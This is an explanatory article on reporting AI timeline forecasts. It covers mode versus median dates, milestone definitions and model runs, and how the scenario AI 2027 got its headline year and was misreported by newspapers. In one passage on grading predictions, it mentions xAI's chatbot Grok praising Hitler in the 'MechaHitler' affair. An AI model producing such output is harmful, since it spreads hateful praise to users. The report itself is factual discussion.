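# How to Report Short AI Timelines: Choosing a Headline Date and Publishing the Probabilities Behind It

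## How a spread of probabilities becomes a single date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all of a leading company's software or matching human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Forecasters usually spread their probability over decades, starting with next year, and keep a little for the possibility that AI never reaches that level, but the public mostly hears one year. Several standard methods reduce the spread to a single year, and they can give dates several years apart for the same beliefs.

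A forecast's headline date is the one date it becomes known by, through its title, its summary or the newspapers. The best-known example is 2027, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their 50% dates were somewhat later. Ordinary speech doesn't separate these two kinds of date, the mode and the median. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the five authors, belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that has revised its forecasts in public several times since. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that on timing they had tried to write down what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

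Some headline dates come with no probability. The AI company Anthropic has predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do almost everything) by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company attaches to this, since "we expect" sounds like more than 50% but some of its other statements sound different. Without that probability, it is hard to know how surprised to be if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

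### The event behind the date

A forecast needs a milestone, which is the defined event it gives a date for. The AI Futures Project uses four milestones that matter here.

- Superhuman Coder (SC) was the coding milestone in the forecasts published with the scenario. As the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines it, SC is an AI system that a company could run, on 5% of its computing power, as 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.
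- Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, in the wording of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

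Changing the milestone changes the date, even when the forecaster and the evidence stay the same. At the turn of 2026 Lifland's 50% date was mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI. By November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected SAR at some point in 2027, but their chances for TED-AI before 2028 ran from 35% to 65%. So "2027" was a fair summary of every author's view about one milestone and of only some authors' views about the other. (Both forecasts are conditional: they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.)

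A forecast date can depend more on how a milestone is worded than on its substance. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. According to AI Futures Project notes, the first definition was "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" and the second was the full automation of all human occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the two dates should be 69 years apart. The same respondents also gave very different answers depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability.

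A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. In the April 2025 forecasts, a SAR had to match a company's best researchers working at 30 times their normal speed and in 30 times their number. In the December 2025 model, it only had to match the best researchers. The easier requirement should move the SAR date a little earlier even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. The project also replaced SC, its main coding milestone, with AC, which requires less efficiency. The difference between an SC date from 2025 and an AC date from 2026 therefore partly reflects the change in definition.

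### Reading dates off one distribution

Once the milestone is fixed, a forecaster's beliefs about its timing form a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible arrival date, including "much later" and "never". These probabilities add up to 100%. The distribution below is a made-up example, as of the start of 2026, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
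|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| 2031 | 7% | 72% |
| 2032 | 5% | 77% |
| 2033 | 4% | 81% |
| 2034 | 3% | 84% |
| 2035 | 3% | 87% |
| Later or never | 13% | – |

The modal year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. Here it is 2027, at 20%. A forecaster who publishes "2027" on this basis sees an 80% chance of being wrong, with an 8% chance that the milestone arrives earlier and a 72% chance that it arrives later. The mode is still the best pick for someone who wins a prize only by naming the exact year.

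The median date is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The running total is 44% at the end of 2028 and 56% at the end of 2029. 50% is halfway between them, so if the chance is spread evenly across 2029, the median is the middle of that year, about two years after the modal year.

Percentiles extend the same idea to other shares of the probability. The 10th percentile is the date by which 10% has accumulated. The total reaches 8% by the end of 2026, and the remaining two points are a tenth of the twenty in 2027, so the date is a tenth of the way into that year, in early February. The 90th percentile falls after 2035, since the total has only reached 87% by then, but we can't date it more exactly from the table. If more than 10% of the probability belongs to "never", there is no 90th percentile.

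In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year of arrival. The chance of arrival is 10% by early 2027 and 28% by the end of that year. "AI by 2027" could refer to any of these, or to the 8% chance of arrival before 2027 begins.

The mean, or average, works badly here because computing it requires multiplying each date by its probability and adding up the results, and "never" has no date. Treating "never" as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite if "never" has any probability at all. Leaving it out gives the mean only for futures in which the milestone arrives, not for the whole forecast. Even if "never" were impossible, the mean would depend heavily on guesses about the distant future. Moving the last 13% of the invented forecast from 2050 to 2100 shifts the mean from early 2032 to late 2038. The median stays at mid-2029 because it depends only on that 13% coming later, not on how much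 later. Real forecasts also leave some probability for distant dates or "never". In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

### Why the most likely year comes early

In the invented forecast the mode falls before the median, as it does in most AI timelines. A milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive earlier than today, so a forecaster who thinks it may be close can spread probability over only a few years on the early side, but over decades on the late side. Statisticians call this a long right tail. No single year in the tail is likely enough to be the mode, but together those years hold a lot of the probability. In the invented forecast, the years from 2030 onwards add up to 44%, which makes the median later without changing the mode.

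Lifland's December 2025 forecast for coding automation was heavily skewed toward later dates. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085, so the gap below the median was five years and the gap above it more than fifty. Part of this skew comes from an expected slowdown in AI progress. In answer to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project pointed out that growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows the further out one projects. If the milestone doesn't come during the present fast growth, each later year brings less progress, and the remaining probability is spread over more years.

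The two statistics also respond differently to new evidence, and a modal headline date can change after a trivial revision but stay the same after a substantial one. Suppose the invented team moves three percentage points from 2027 to 2028, leaving 17% and 19%. The modal year changes from 2027 to 2028, but the median stays the same. If the team instead moved six points from 2028 to "later or never", a real shift towards pessimism about near-term progress, the median would move half a year later, to the end of 2029, but the modal year would still be 2027.

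The mode also depends on the length of the intervals. If the 20% for 2027 splits into 9% for the first half and 11% for the second, and the 16% for 2028 into 12% and 4%, the most likely half-year is the first half of 2028, even though the most likely year is still 2027. With two-year intervals starting in 2026, 2026–27 and 2028–29 tie for most likely at 28% each. Shorter intervals also make the mode less probable, at 12% for the half-year against 20% for the year, so a more precise modal date is less likely to be correct. The median avoids these problems because it depends only on the running total.

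### Where the distribution comes from

Some forecasters write down their distributions by judgement alone. Others build a quantitative model, which takes in a set of numbers, its parameters, and returns a date. A very small one appears in the AI Futures Project's update of August 2026. It concerns coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the excess of this factor over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at the point where AC arrives. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, so:

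months until AC = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. This calculation is a median-parameter run, which runs the model once with every parameter at its median. It is quick to do, easy to explain, and gives one tidy story about how events unfold.

It also leaves out the uncertainty in the parameters. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound on present uplift, while an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 had given an average of 4x. Using 4x in the formula moves AC about eight months earlier, while using 1.04x moves it almost two years later. The result is again a long right tail, this time because of the arithmetic of growth from a small base.

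Forecasters usually account for such uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They assign probabilities to a range of values for each parameter. A computer then draws one value for each parameter at random, runs the model, records the date, and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of runs that land in each year is the model's probability distribution. The simulated median is the middle date when all the recorded dates are put in order.

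The simulated median often differs from the result of the median-parameter run, as a second invented case shows. Suppose a milestone requires two stages in sequence, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years, regardless of how long the other takes. The median for each stage is two years, so the median-parameter run gives four. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven. The median-parameter run is three years too early because it uses two years for both stages, when there is a five-in-nine chance that at least one takes six.

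The median-parameter run can also give a date that is too late. If finishing either of the two stages were enough, it would give two years, while the simulated median would be one. The two methods can disagree when several uncertainties combine, but they agree when only one parameter is uncertain and the date always moves in the same direction as that parameter rises.

The project's full model has 33 parameters, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. One of them governs whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR's note warns that this parameter alone could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049, so setting it to its median is a consequential choice. A yes-or-no assumption is a bigger problem because it has no middle value, and a single run has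 to use one answer or the other. For example, one of the April 2025 models, run with median parameters, gave January 2027 for SC if the growth was faster than exponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. A simulation can include both answers by dividing its runs between them in proportion to their probabilities.

This matters more for some models than for others. In November 2026, one simple extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues gave July or September 2027 for SAR, depending on whether they allowed for parameter uncertainty. That gap is small compared with the other uncertainties. For the larger models, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* acknowledges that the two figures sometimes differ significantly.

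That post responded to press coverage that had missed the distinction. According to the project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old modal year with a median-parameter run of its new model, and so had misstated how much its views had changed. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. With the invented forecast, a newspaper that quoted the mode one year and the median the next would report a delay of about two years, even though the forecast had not changed.

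A date calculated from a model is only a model output. The all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes after allowing for what the model leaves out. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for AC. His own median was mid-2032, partly to allow for mistakes in the model that he hadn't found. For TED-AI, he put his own median a year and a half before the model's, because he expected progress after AI automates coding to be faster than the model predicted. Kokotajlo kept the median from his version of the model and widened the distribution on both sides. Each forecaster could therefore report five dates for a single milestone: a mode, a median and a median-parameter date from the model, and a mode and a median of his own.

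## How AI 2027 got its date

Work on *AI 2027* began in January 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. By the time the scenario came out on 3 April 2025, his median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, but the story still had AI overtaking humans in 2027 and the title kept that year. The authors have since had to explain several times what the year meant.

### A year older than the models

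The date began as Kokotajlo's personal estimate. His median had been 2027 since December 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's list of its members' past forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the reasoning behind the date was largely intuitive when drafting began. AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to work through tasks with many steps over a long time, and the main job left was to train them for that.

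Although his own median at the time was 2038, Lifland wrote most of the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. The team did its quantitative timelines forecast fairly late. Lifland said the forecast mainly explained their reasoning, and that they hadn't taken the story's dates from it. So the year 2027 didn't come from a model, although the two models the team published with the scenario gave similar dates, with medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC).

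While they worked on the scenario, the two forecasters moved towards each other. After publication both moved later.

| When | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

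Small differences in this table don't mean much, because the statements behind it concern slightly different milestones. For example, Kokotajlo's 2027 date, from November 2023, was for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people were doing remotely at the time. His 2028 date, from April 2025, was for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

Kokotajlo still gave 2027 as his median in January 2025. In February, about two months before publication, he announced that he had moved it to 2028. He said that an argument by Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him. Their method, called benchmarks and gaps, estimates when AI will master a set of test tasks and then adds time for the ways real work is harder. He suspected that he was open to the argument because his intuitions had already shifted in response to events such as a slowdown in the gains from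 pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

### Why the year stayed

By February the draft was nearly final. Lifland later explained on an online forum that changing the date to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting. In 2026 he told AXRP that the team could adjust the story's figures for computing power without much trouble, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have been a large job.

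The way Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario probably explains why. They started with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued to the end, then scrapped the result and started again. In a story built this way, each event depends on the ones before it. If AI automated research a year later in the story, they would have had to work out what the rival companies, the Chinese government and the White House each did with the extra year.

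Alexander was blunter in *Introducing AI 2027*, the post announcing the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, "and because it would be annoying to change".

Lifland also said that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, since giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. The other authors considered 2027 plausible enough to be happy to help. The team therefore didn't use Lifland's 2031 or a compromise such as 2029 or 2030, which a forum reader thought would have been the natural choice. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 by then, but the team kept 2027 because changing the date would have taken work and 2027 was still his mode. Lifland later conceded that it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between their two views. He hadn't really considered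 it, because 2027 seemed plausible and Kokotajlo was leading the project.

Some readers suspected that the team had picked an early year to frighten people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed the timeline was that short. His public statements support this, since he gave a 2027 median in 2023, 2024 and as late as January 2025. Lifland said he had not explicitly considered how well the scenario would spread when choosing the year. But he thought he had given some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, and he wasn't sure whether this had affected his decision.

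### Choosing the title

The AI 2027 team considered at least one title without the year. Kokotajlo later said, in reply to a complaint about the title from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the team had held an internal survey on what to call the scenario. He had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third.

His first choice came from a blog post he wrote in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted AI developments year by year and held up well. He saw the new scenario as the sequel he had promised. Before the survey, his runner-up was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". After discussions with the team, he became convinced that the title should be short and include "27". He used the runner-up as an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario on a forum.

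With hindsight, Kokotajlo thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" was the only alternative that would have been a better title than "AI 2027". One reader objected to that title because the scenario spends only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like and is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive. The web address the survey proposed for it also contained the year, so 2027 might have become the headline date anyway. Another reader thought none of the alternatives would have attracted as much attention as "AI 2027".

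### What readers could find out at launch

On its front page, AI 2027 presented its scenario as a "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like over the next decade. It added that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". Both statements were in the main text, but readers could not learn from either how likely 2027 was or whether the authors expected AGI by then.

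That information was in footnote 1, attached to the "best guess" sentence. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote there that they disagreed somewhat among themselves about timelines, that their median date for AGI was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts", and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". They gave no year for the median and referred readers to the separate timelines forecast.

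Footnote 3 can mislead anyone who checks the launch wording on today's site, where it is attached to a sentence about the authors' medians. At launch, it followed a sentence about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that the company was aiming for superintelligence. In the footnote, the authors warned against dismissing such talk as hype and called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. *The AI 2027 Report* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a reprint of the front page, shows that both footnotes were still in their original places a month after launch.

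Alexander's blog post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", was much more open. Alexander gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and put the other team members' medians, including his own, in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw roughly a four-in-five chance of slower progress.

One year can fit both this description and "something like our mode". In the invented forecast of the previous section, the most likely year is 2027, and the running total reaches 20% in early August of that year. A milestone reached then would fall in the most likely year but still be earlier than in 80% of the possibilities. However, "our best guess" and "80th percentile fast scenario" give readers very different impressions, and the front page used "our best guess".

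A passage in the scenario could have added to the confusion. In a box on why their uncertainty grows after 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues described AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027. They called this "roughly our median guess" but said it could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. The range of speeds suggests that the guess was about how long this stage would take once it began, but a reader who had missed the footnote could easily have taken 2027 for the median date.

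In the foreword to the scenario's PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that "much of this is guesswork" but did not mention a mode or a median.

The disclosure at launch was in a footnote, which was accurate but easy to miss. Some months later, one blogger published a long critique arguing that the 2027 dates were far too early. Kokotajlo replied that the authors all agreed timelines were longer than 2027. The blogger hadn't noticed the footnote until someone pointed it out, and called it very small and easy to miss. But the blogger didn't think the authors had misrepresented anything, because their views were clear from the research pages. Kokotajlo said the team had since moved the footnote up to the title in response to this kind of criticism, and that they could perhaps have put it in the main text.

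### The note of November 2025

On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a bracketed paragraph to the main text on the front page of AI 2027, saying it was meant to prevent misunderstandings. They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at the time of publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The words "somewhat longer" link to an explanation of right-skewed histograms (those with a long right tail), and another link leads to their latest forecasts.

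The note corrects the main misunderstanding, but "somewhat longer" is vague. It meant one year for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. The note also gives the authors a single shared modal year. Lifland made a slightly weaker claim to AXRP, that basically all of the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to the modal year. The launch medians were also out of date by the time of the note, since Kokotajlo's had moved to about 2030 and Lifland's to 2035.

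One forum reader urged the team to rename the scenario, arguing that many people remember only a title and would take any later forecast for a retreat. Kokotajlo shared the worry but disliked the idea. He thought renaming had serious drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something the team had been saying since the beginning, though he allowed that they might have to do it. The team kept the name *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had also said that they were planning a blog post about their timelines and a second large scenario, "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median.

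### The newspapers in early 2026

Newspapers treated 2027 as the forecast from early on. In May 2025 the New York Times published Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Kokotajlo, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". At the end of December, the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates, and several outlets reported that the forecast had been pushed back, including the Washington Post, under the headline "The world has a few more years".

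Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead wrote a correction, which the AI Futures Project published on 27 January 2026. They named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc, and sorted the articles' mistakes into three groups.

The authors complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied they were confident about 2027. Inc's headline, "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", also gets the milestone wrong. In the scenario, AI surpasses humans in 2027 but doesn't kill them until mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings.

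The complaint against the Guardian is weaker. The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's article, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. That version says Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", which suggests a firm earlier prediction. But it also says that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quotes Kokotajlo's statement that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. A careful reader could have worked out that the team had never been sure of the year, although the headline and opening sentence suggested otherwise.

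Setting an old mode against a new median distorted the comparison more than any other mistake. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, but then reported that the updated model predicted this for the 2030s "rather than 2027", as if the two were the same kind of date. The later figure came from a median-parameter run of the new model. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with the new medians that Kokotajlo had given in a social media post.

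The remaining mistake was attributing Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The project's website let visitors run the new model with different forecasters' parameters, and it showed the results for Lifland's by default. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror took these results for Kokotajlo's view, so some retellings gave 2034 as his date for superintelligence. The website labelled the parameters as Lifland's at the top left, but Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027* and the person newspapers usually quoted. Because Lifland had longer timelines, the mix-up made Kokotajlo's change of mind look bigger than it was.

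The authors admitted that they had given their old medians and new mode too little prominence, which seems fair. A journalist who went to the front page in January 2026 would have found a year for the old mode but only "somewhat longer" for the old medians. To compare like with like, the journalist would have needed either Kokotajlo's old median of 2028, which was in a blog post from the previous April, or a new mode to set beside 2027. The project responded by publishing its old and new figures together and changing the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

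This probably reached far fewer people than the articles did. In the comments on the forum version of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors said they had written to every publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors. A reader advised them to write directly to the journalists and their editors next time.

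### How far the forecasts really moved

The table below separates like-for-like comparisons from mixed ones. It treats a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year, as Lifland did when he compiled the history of the two men's forecasts.

| Forecaster and milestone | Kind of date | April 2025 | Turn of 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | Median both times | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
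| Lifland, AGI | Median both times | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
| Lifland, coding automation | Median both times | 2030 (SC) | Mid-2032 (AC) | About 2 years |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | Mode, then median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
| Newspapers, superintelligence | Year in the scenario, then a model run with Lifland's parameters | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |

For Kokotajlo, about one year of the apparent delay comes purely from switching statistics, and the other two and a half years are a real change of view. The seven-year figure compares a mode with a median-parameter run, Kokotajlo's view with Lifland's, and a forecaster's belief with a model's output. The two-year figure in the third row probably understates how far Lifland's views about coding moved, because AC is an easier milestone than SC.

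The newspapers were therefore right that the forecasts had become later by enough to be worth reporting. They were less accurate about the timing, because they presented the change as the result of the December model when most of it was already public. In November, Kokotajlo had said "around 2030", which by Lifland's way of counting is less than half a year earlier than his January median. Lifland's own median was already 2035 in November, partly because of early results from the same model, and if anything his January median was slightly earlier.

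The Guardian and the Independent both quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The Independent introduced this as his explanation of the December revision, but the AI Futures Project's list of past statements dates it to November, before the new model came out.

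## The view that one plausible year is enough

Lifland has defended naming a single year, even one the forecaster thinks will probably be wrong. A reader on an online forum called it a bit disingenuous to build a scenario around the most likely year when the team's medians were later. Lifland replied that using the most likely year was fine as long as it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecasters were open about what it was.

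People who hold this view value a definite date mainly because it lets others test the forecast. On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Critics can check a prediction that AI will automate coding in early 2027, but they can't prove a forecaster wrong for saying only that AI may transform society in the coming decades. The team also urged critics to publish their disagreements, so that people could work out years later who had been right.

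Dates also help the writers. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and thought it worth attempting for the same reason the US military games out a conflict over Taiwan. Working through the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they had missed. That is hard to do without dates, because so much of the story depends on who is ahead and by how many months.

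Another argument is that forecasters have a duty to warn. In the forum argument over the title, one participant said that people who believe timelines are this short should say so publicly and loudly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can be proved wrong if nothing happens. Another thought the exact year mattered little, because nobody would hold the title against the team if AI had plainly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, and calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism if it hadn't. When a reader elsewhere suggested that public figures should lean towards later dates out of prudence, someone replied that prudence could equally mean warning people about a danger with less than an even chance of arriving so soon. That is a good reason to tell people about a 20% chance, but it doesn't justify omitting the probability.

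Lifland told AXRP that the scenario got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases, and that many readers moved in the right direction, towards thinking AI could arrive quickly. The team had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios to encourage debate, but the entries were less exciting than they had hoped. Lifland also thought the name had led more people than expected to focus on the timing.

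### How much the percentile condition allows

Lifland's condition allows a wide choice of headline years. In the invented forecast used earlier, the 15th percentile falls in May 2027 and the 85th in May 2035, so a forecaster could name any year from 2027 to 2035 and roughly satisfy it. The same forecaster could pick 2027 to alarm readers or 2034 to calm them without changing any beliefs. Real forecasts can allow an even wider range. Lifland told AXRP that his 20th percentile for an Automated Coder was around the end of 2027 and his 75th was in the late 2030s or perhaps 2040, and the range he would permit is wider than that.

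The condition does exclude some modal years. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The chance is 10% for the coming year, 9% for the year after and 8.1% for the one after that, so the coming year is the most likely one, and this stays true each year until the milestone arrives. The median is between six and seven years away. The milestone has only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of the coming year, so the condition rules that year out.

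Alexander described AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which puts 2027 at about the 20th percentile, plausible enough to pass this test. But many other years would also have passed, so the view relies mostly on its requirement to be open about the date.

### Four months or six

Another participant in that discussion guessed that the team had chosen 2027 partly for concreteness, and compared the choice to estimating how long a project will take. The best estimate might be six months even though the listed steps add up to four, because the other two months are a buffer for delays, some expected and some not. Six months is more useful to anyone planning around the project, but a colleague who wants to follow the reasoning or improve the plan may get more from the four-month version, where every step is open to criticism. On this reading, 2027 was the date if things went roughly as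 expected, and the later medians allowed for delays that were individually unexpected.

The reader who had raised the original complaint wasn't convinced. They thought "roughly as expected" meant somewhere between 2028 and 2031, and that 2027 was the date if every improvement in AI arrived without setbacks.

A plan that assumes the most likely duration for every step can give a date earlier than both the median and the mode. Suppose a project has four steps, each of which takes one month but has a 40% chance of needing a second. One month is the most likely duration for each step, so the plan takes four months. But the chance that all four steps finish on time is only 0.6⁴, or 13%. The median is six months, and the most likely totals are five and six months, at 35% each.

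The project analogy and the appeal to the modal year are separate defences, so a date that satisfies one may fail the other. The analogy is also a better argument for publishing two numbers than for publishing one, because a client who was given only the builder's four-month figure would soon be angry.

Lifland described a related problem on AXRP. If each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thought the team had probably put too few such events in the story.

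### What a missed year would prove

The promise to stand corrected is harder to keep than it sounds. In the invented forecast, the modal year is wrong four times in five even if the team's probabilities are perfect, so a miss is weak evidence against them. Imagine a reader who trusts that team and a sceptic equally at the start of 2026. The team gives a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and the sceptic gives 2%. If nothing has arrived by then, the reader's trust in the team should fall from 50% to:

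0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.98) ≈ 42%

An arrival would be far more informative, and would raise it to 93%.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the blogger who had missed the scenario's footnote imagined spending Christmas 2027 "sipping eggnog and gloating about how right I was". But the team's medians were also later than 2027, so an uneventful 2027 would have been weak evidence against its actual forecasts.

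A miss would count for more now that Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It would contradict what each of them thought likely, not just a modal year.

### Checking the story against events

A dated story gives people something to check long before its final year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reviewed the part of the scenario set in 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that most of the descriptive predictions had held up. In the story, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but struggle to attract many users. In July 2025, OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the agent also struggled to catch on. But the race between companies was closer than predicted, with the leader up to two months ahead of its American rivals instead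 of three to nine.

Even concrete predictions can be hard to grade. The team had predicted that 2025 would bring no chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in the "MechaHitler" affair. But a footnote in the scenario limited the prediction to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged, and users had encouraged some of Grok's behaviour.

For things they could count, such as computing power and company revenue, Lifland and Kokotajlo worked out a pace. A pace of 100% means that reality is keeping up with the story, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%, which they used to rescale the forecast:

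months from April 2025 in reality = months from April 2025 in the story ÷ pace

In the story, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence spans 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

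By August the pace had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At a 75% pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Because of this check, Kokotajlo moved his own forecast for that milestone one month earlier than his model's output, a modest adjustment that was probably sensible.

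The pace depends heavily on the graders' choices. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averaged the predictions within each category first, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen, wouldn't dominate. Taken individually, the predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the August grading, the worst miss was on public attention to AI. A member of the team later accepted that this measure perhaps shouldn't have counted towards the pace, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

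People disagreed more sharply about how much AI speeds up its own development, which the blog Second Thoughts considered the most important part of the forecast. On that measure the February pace was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that this was mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and that the rate of increase since then was similar to what they had expected. Lifland added that nobody could observe the speed-up directly, so the figure was "more of an educated guess". Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues took a new estimate from METR to imply that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Because this measure went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months, a single pace is an unreliable basis for rescaling a date.

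A scenario's accuracy about its early years may also be weak evidence for its later ones. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 is two stories, one in which events are fairly normal until early 2027 and another in which AI leaps from doing well on tests to taking over most office work. Kokotajlo has described it similarly, as about two years of ordinary trends followed by an intelligence explosion. Lifland expected some evidence about the leap to appear beforehand, but agreed that it would need careful interpretation and might not include anything obviously conclusive.

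Outsiders can grade a dated forecast too. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, also predicted AGI by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum writer judged three of the essay's major predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open, and two too early to grade. The writer also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

All this checking relies on the dates of events inside the forecast and doesn't need a year in the title. Kokotajlo and Lifland could have graded "What Superintelligence Looks Like" the same way.

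### Why detail makes a story more convincing

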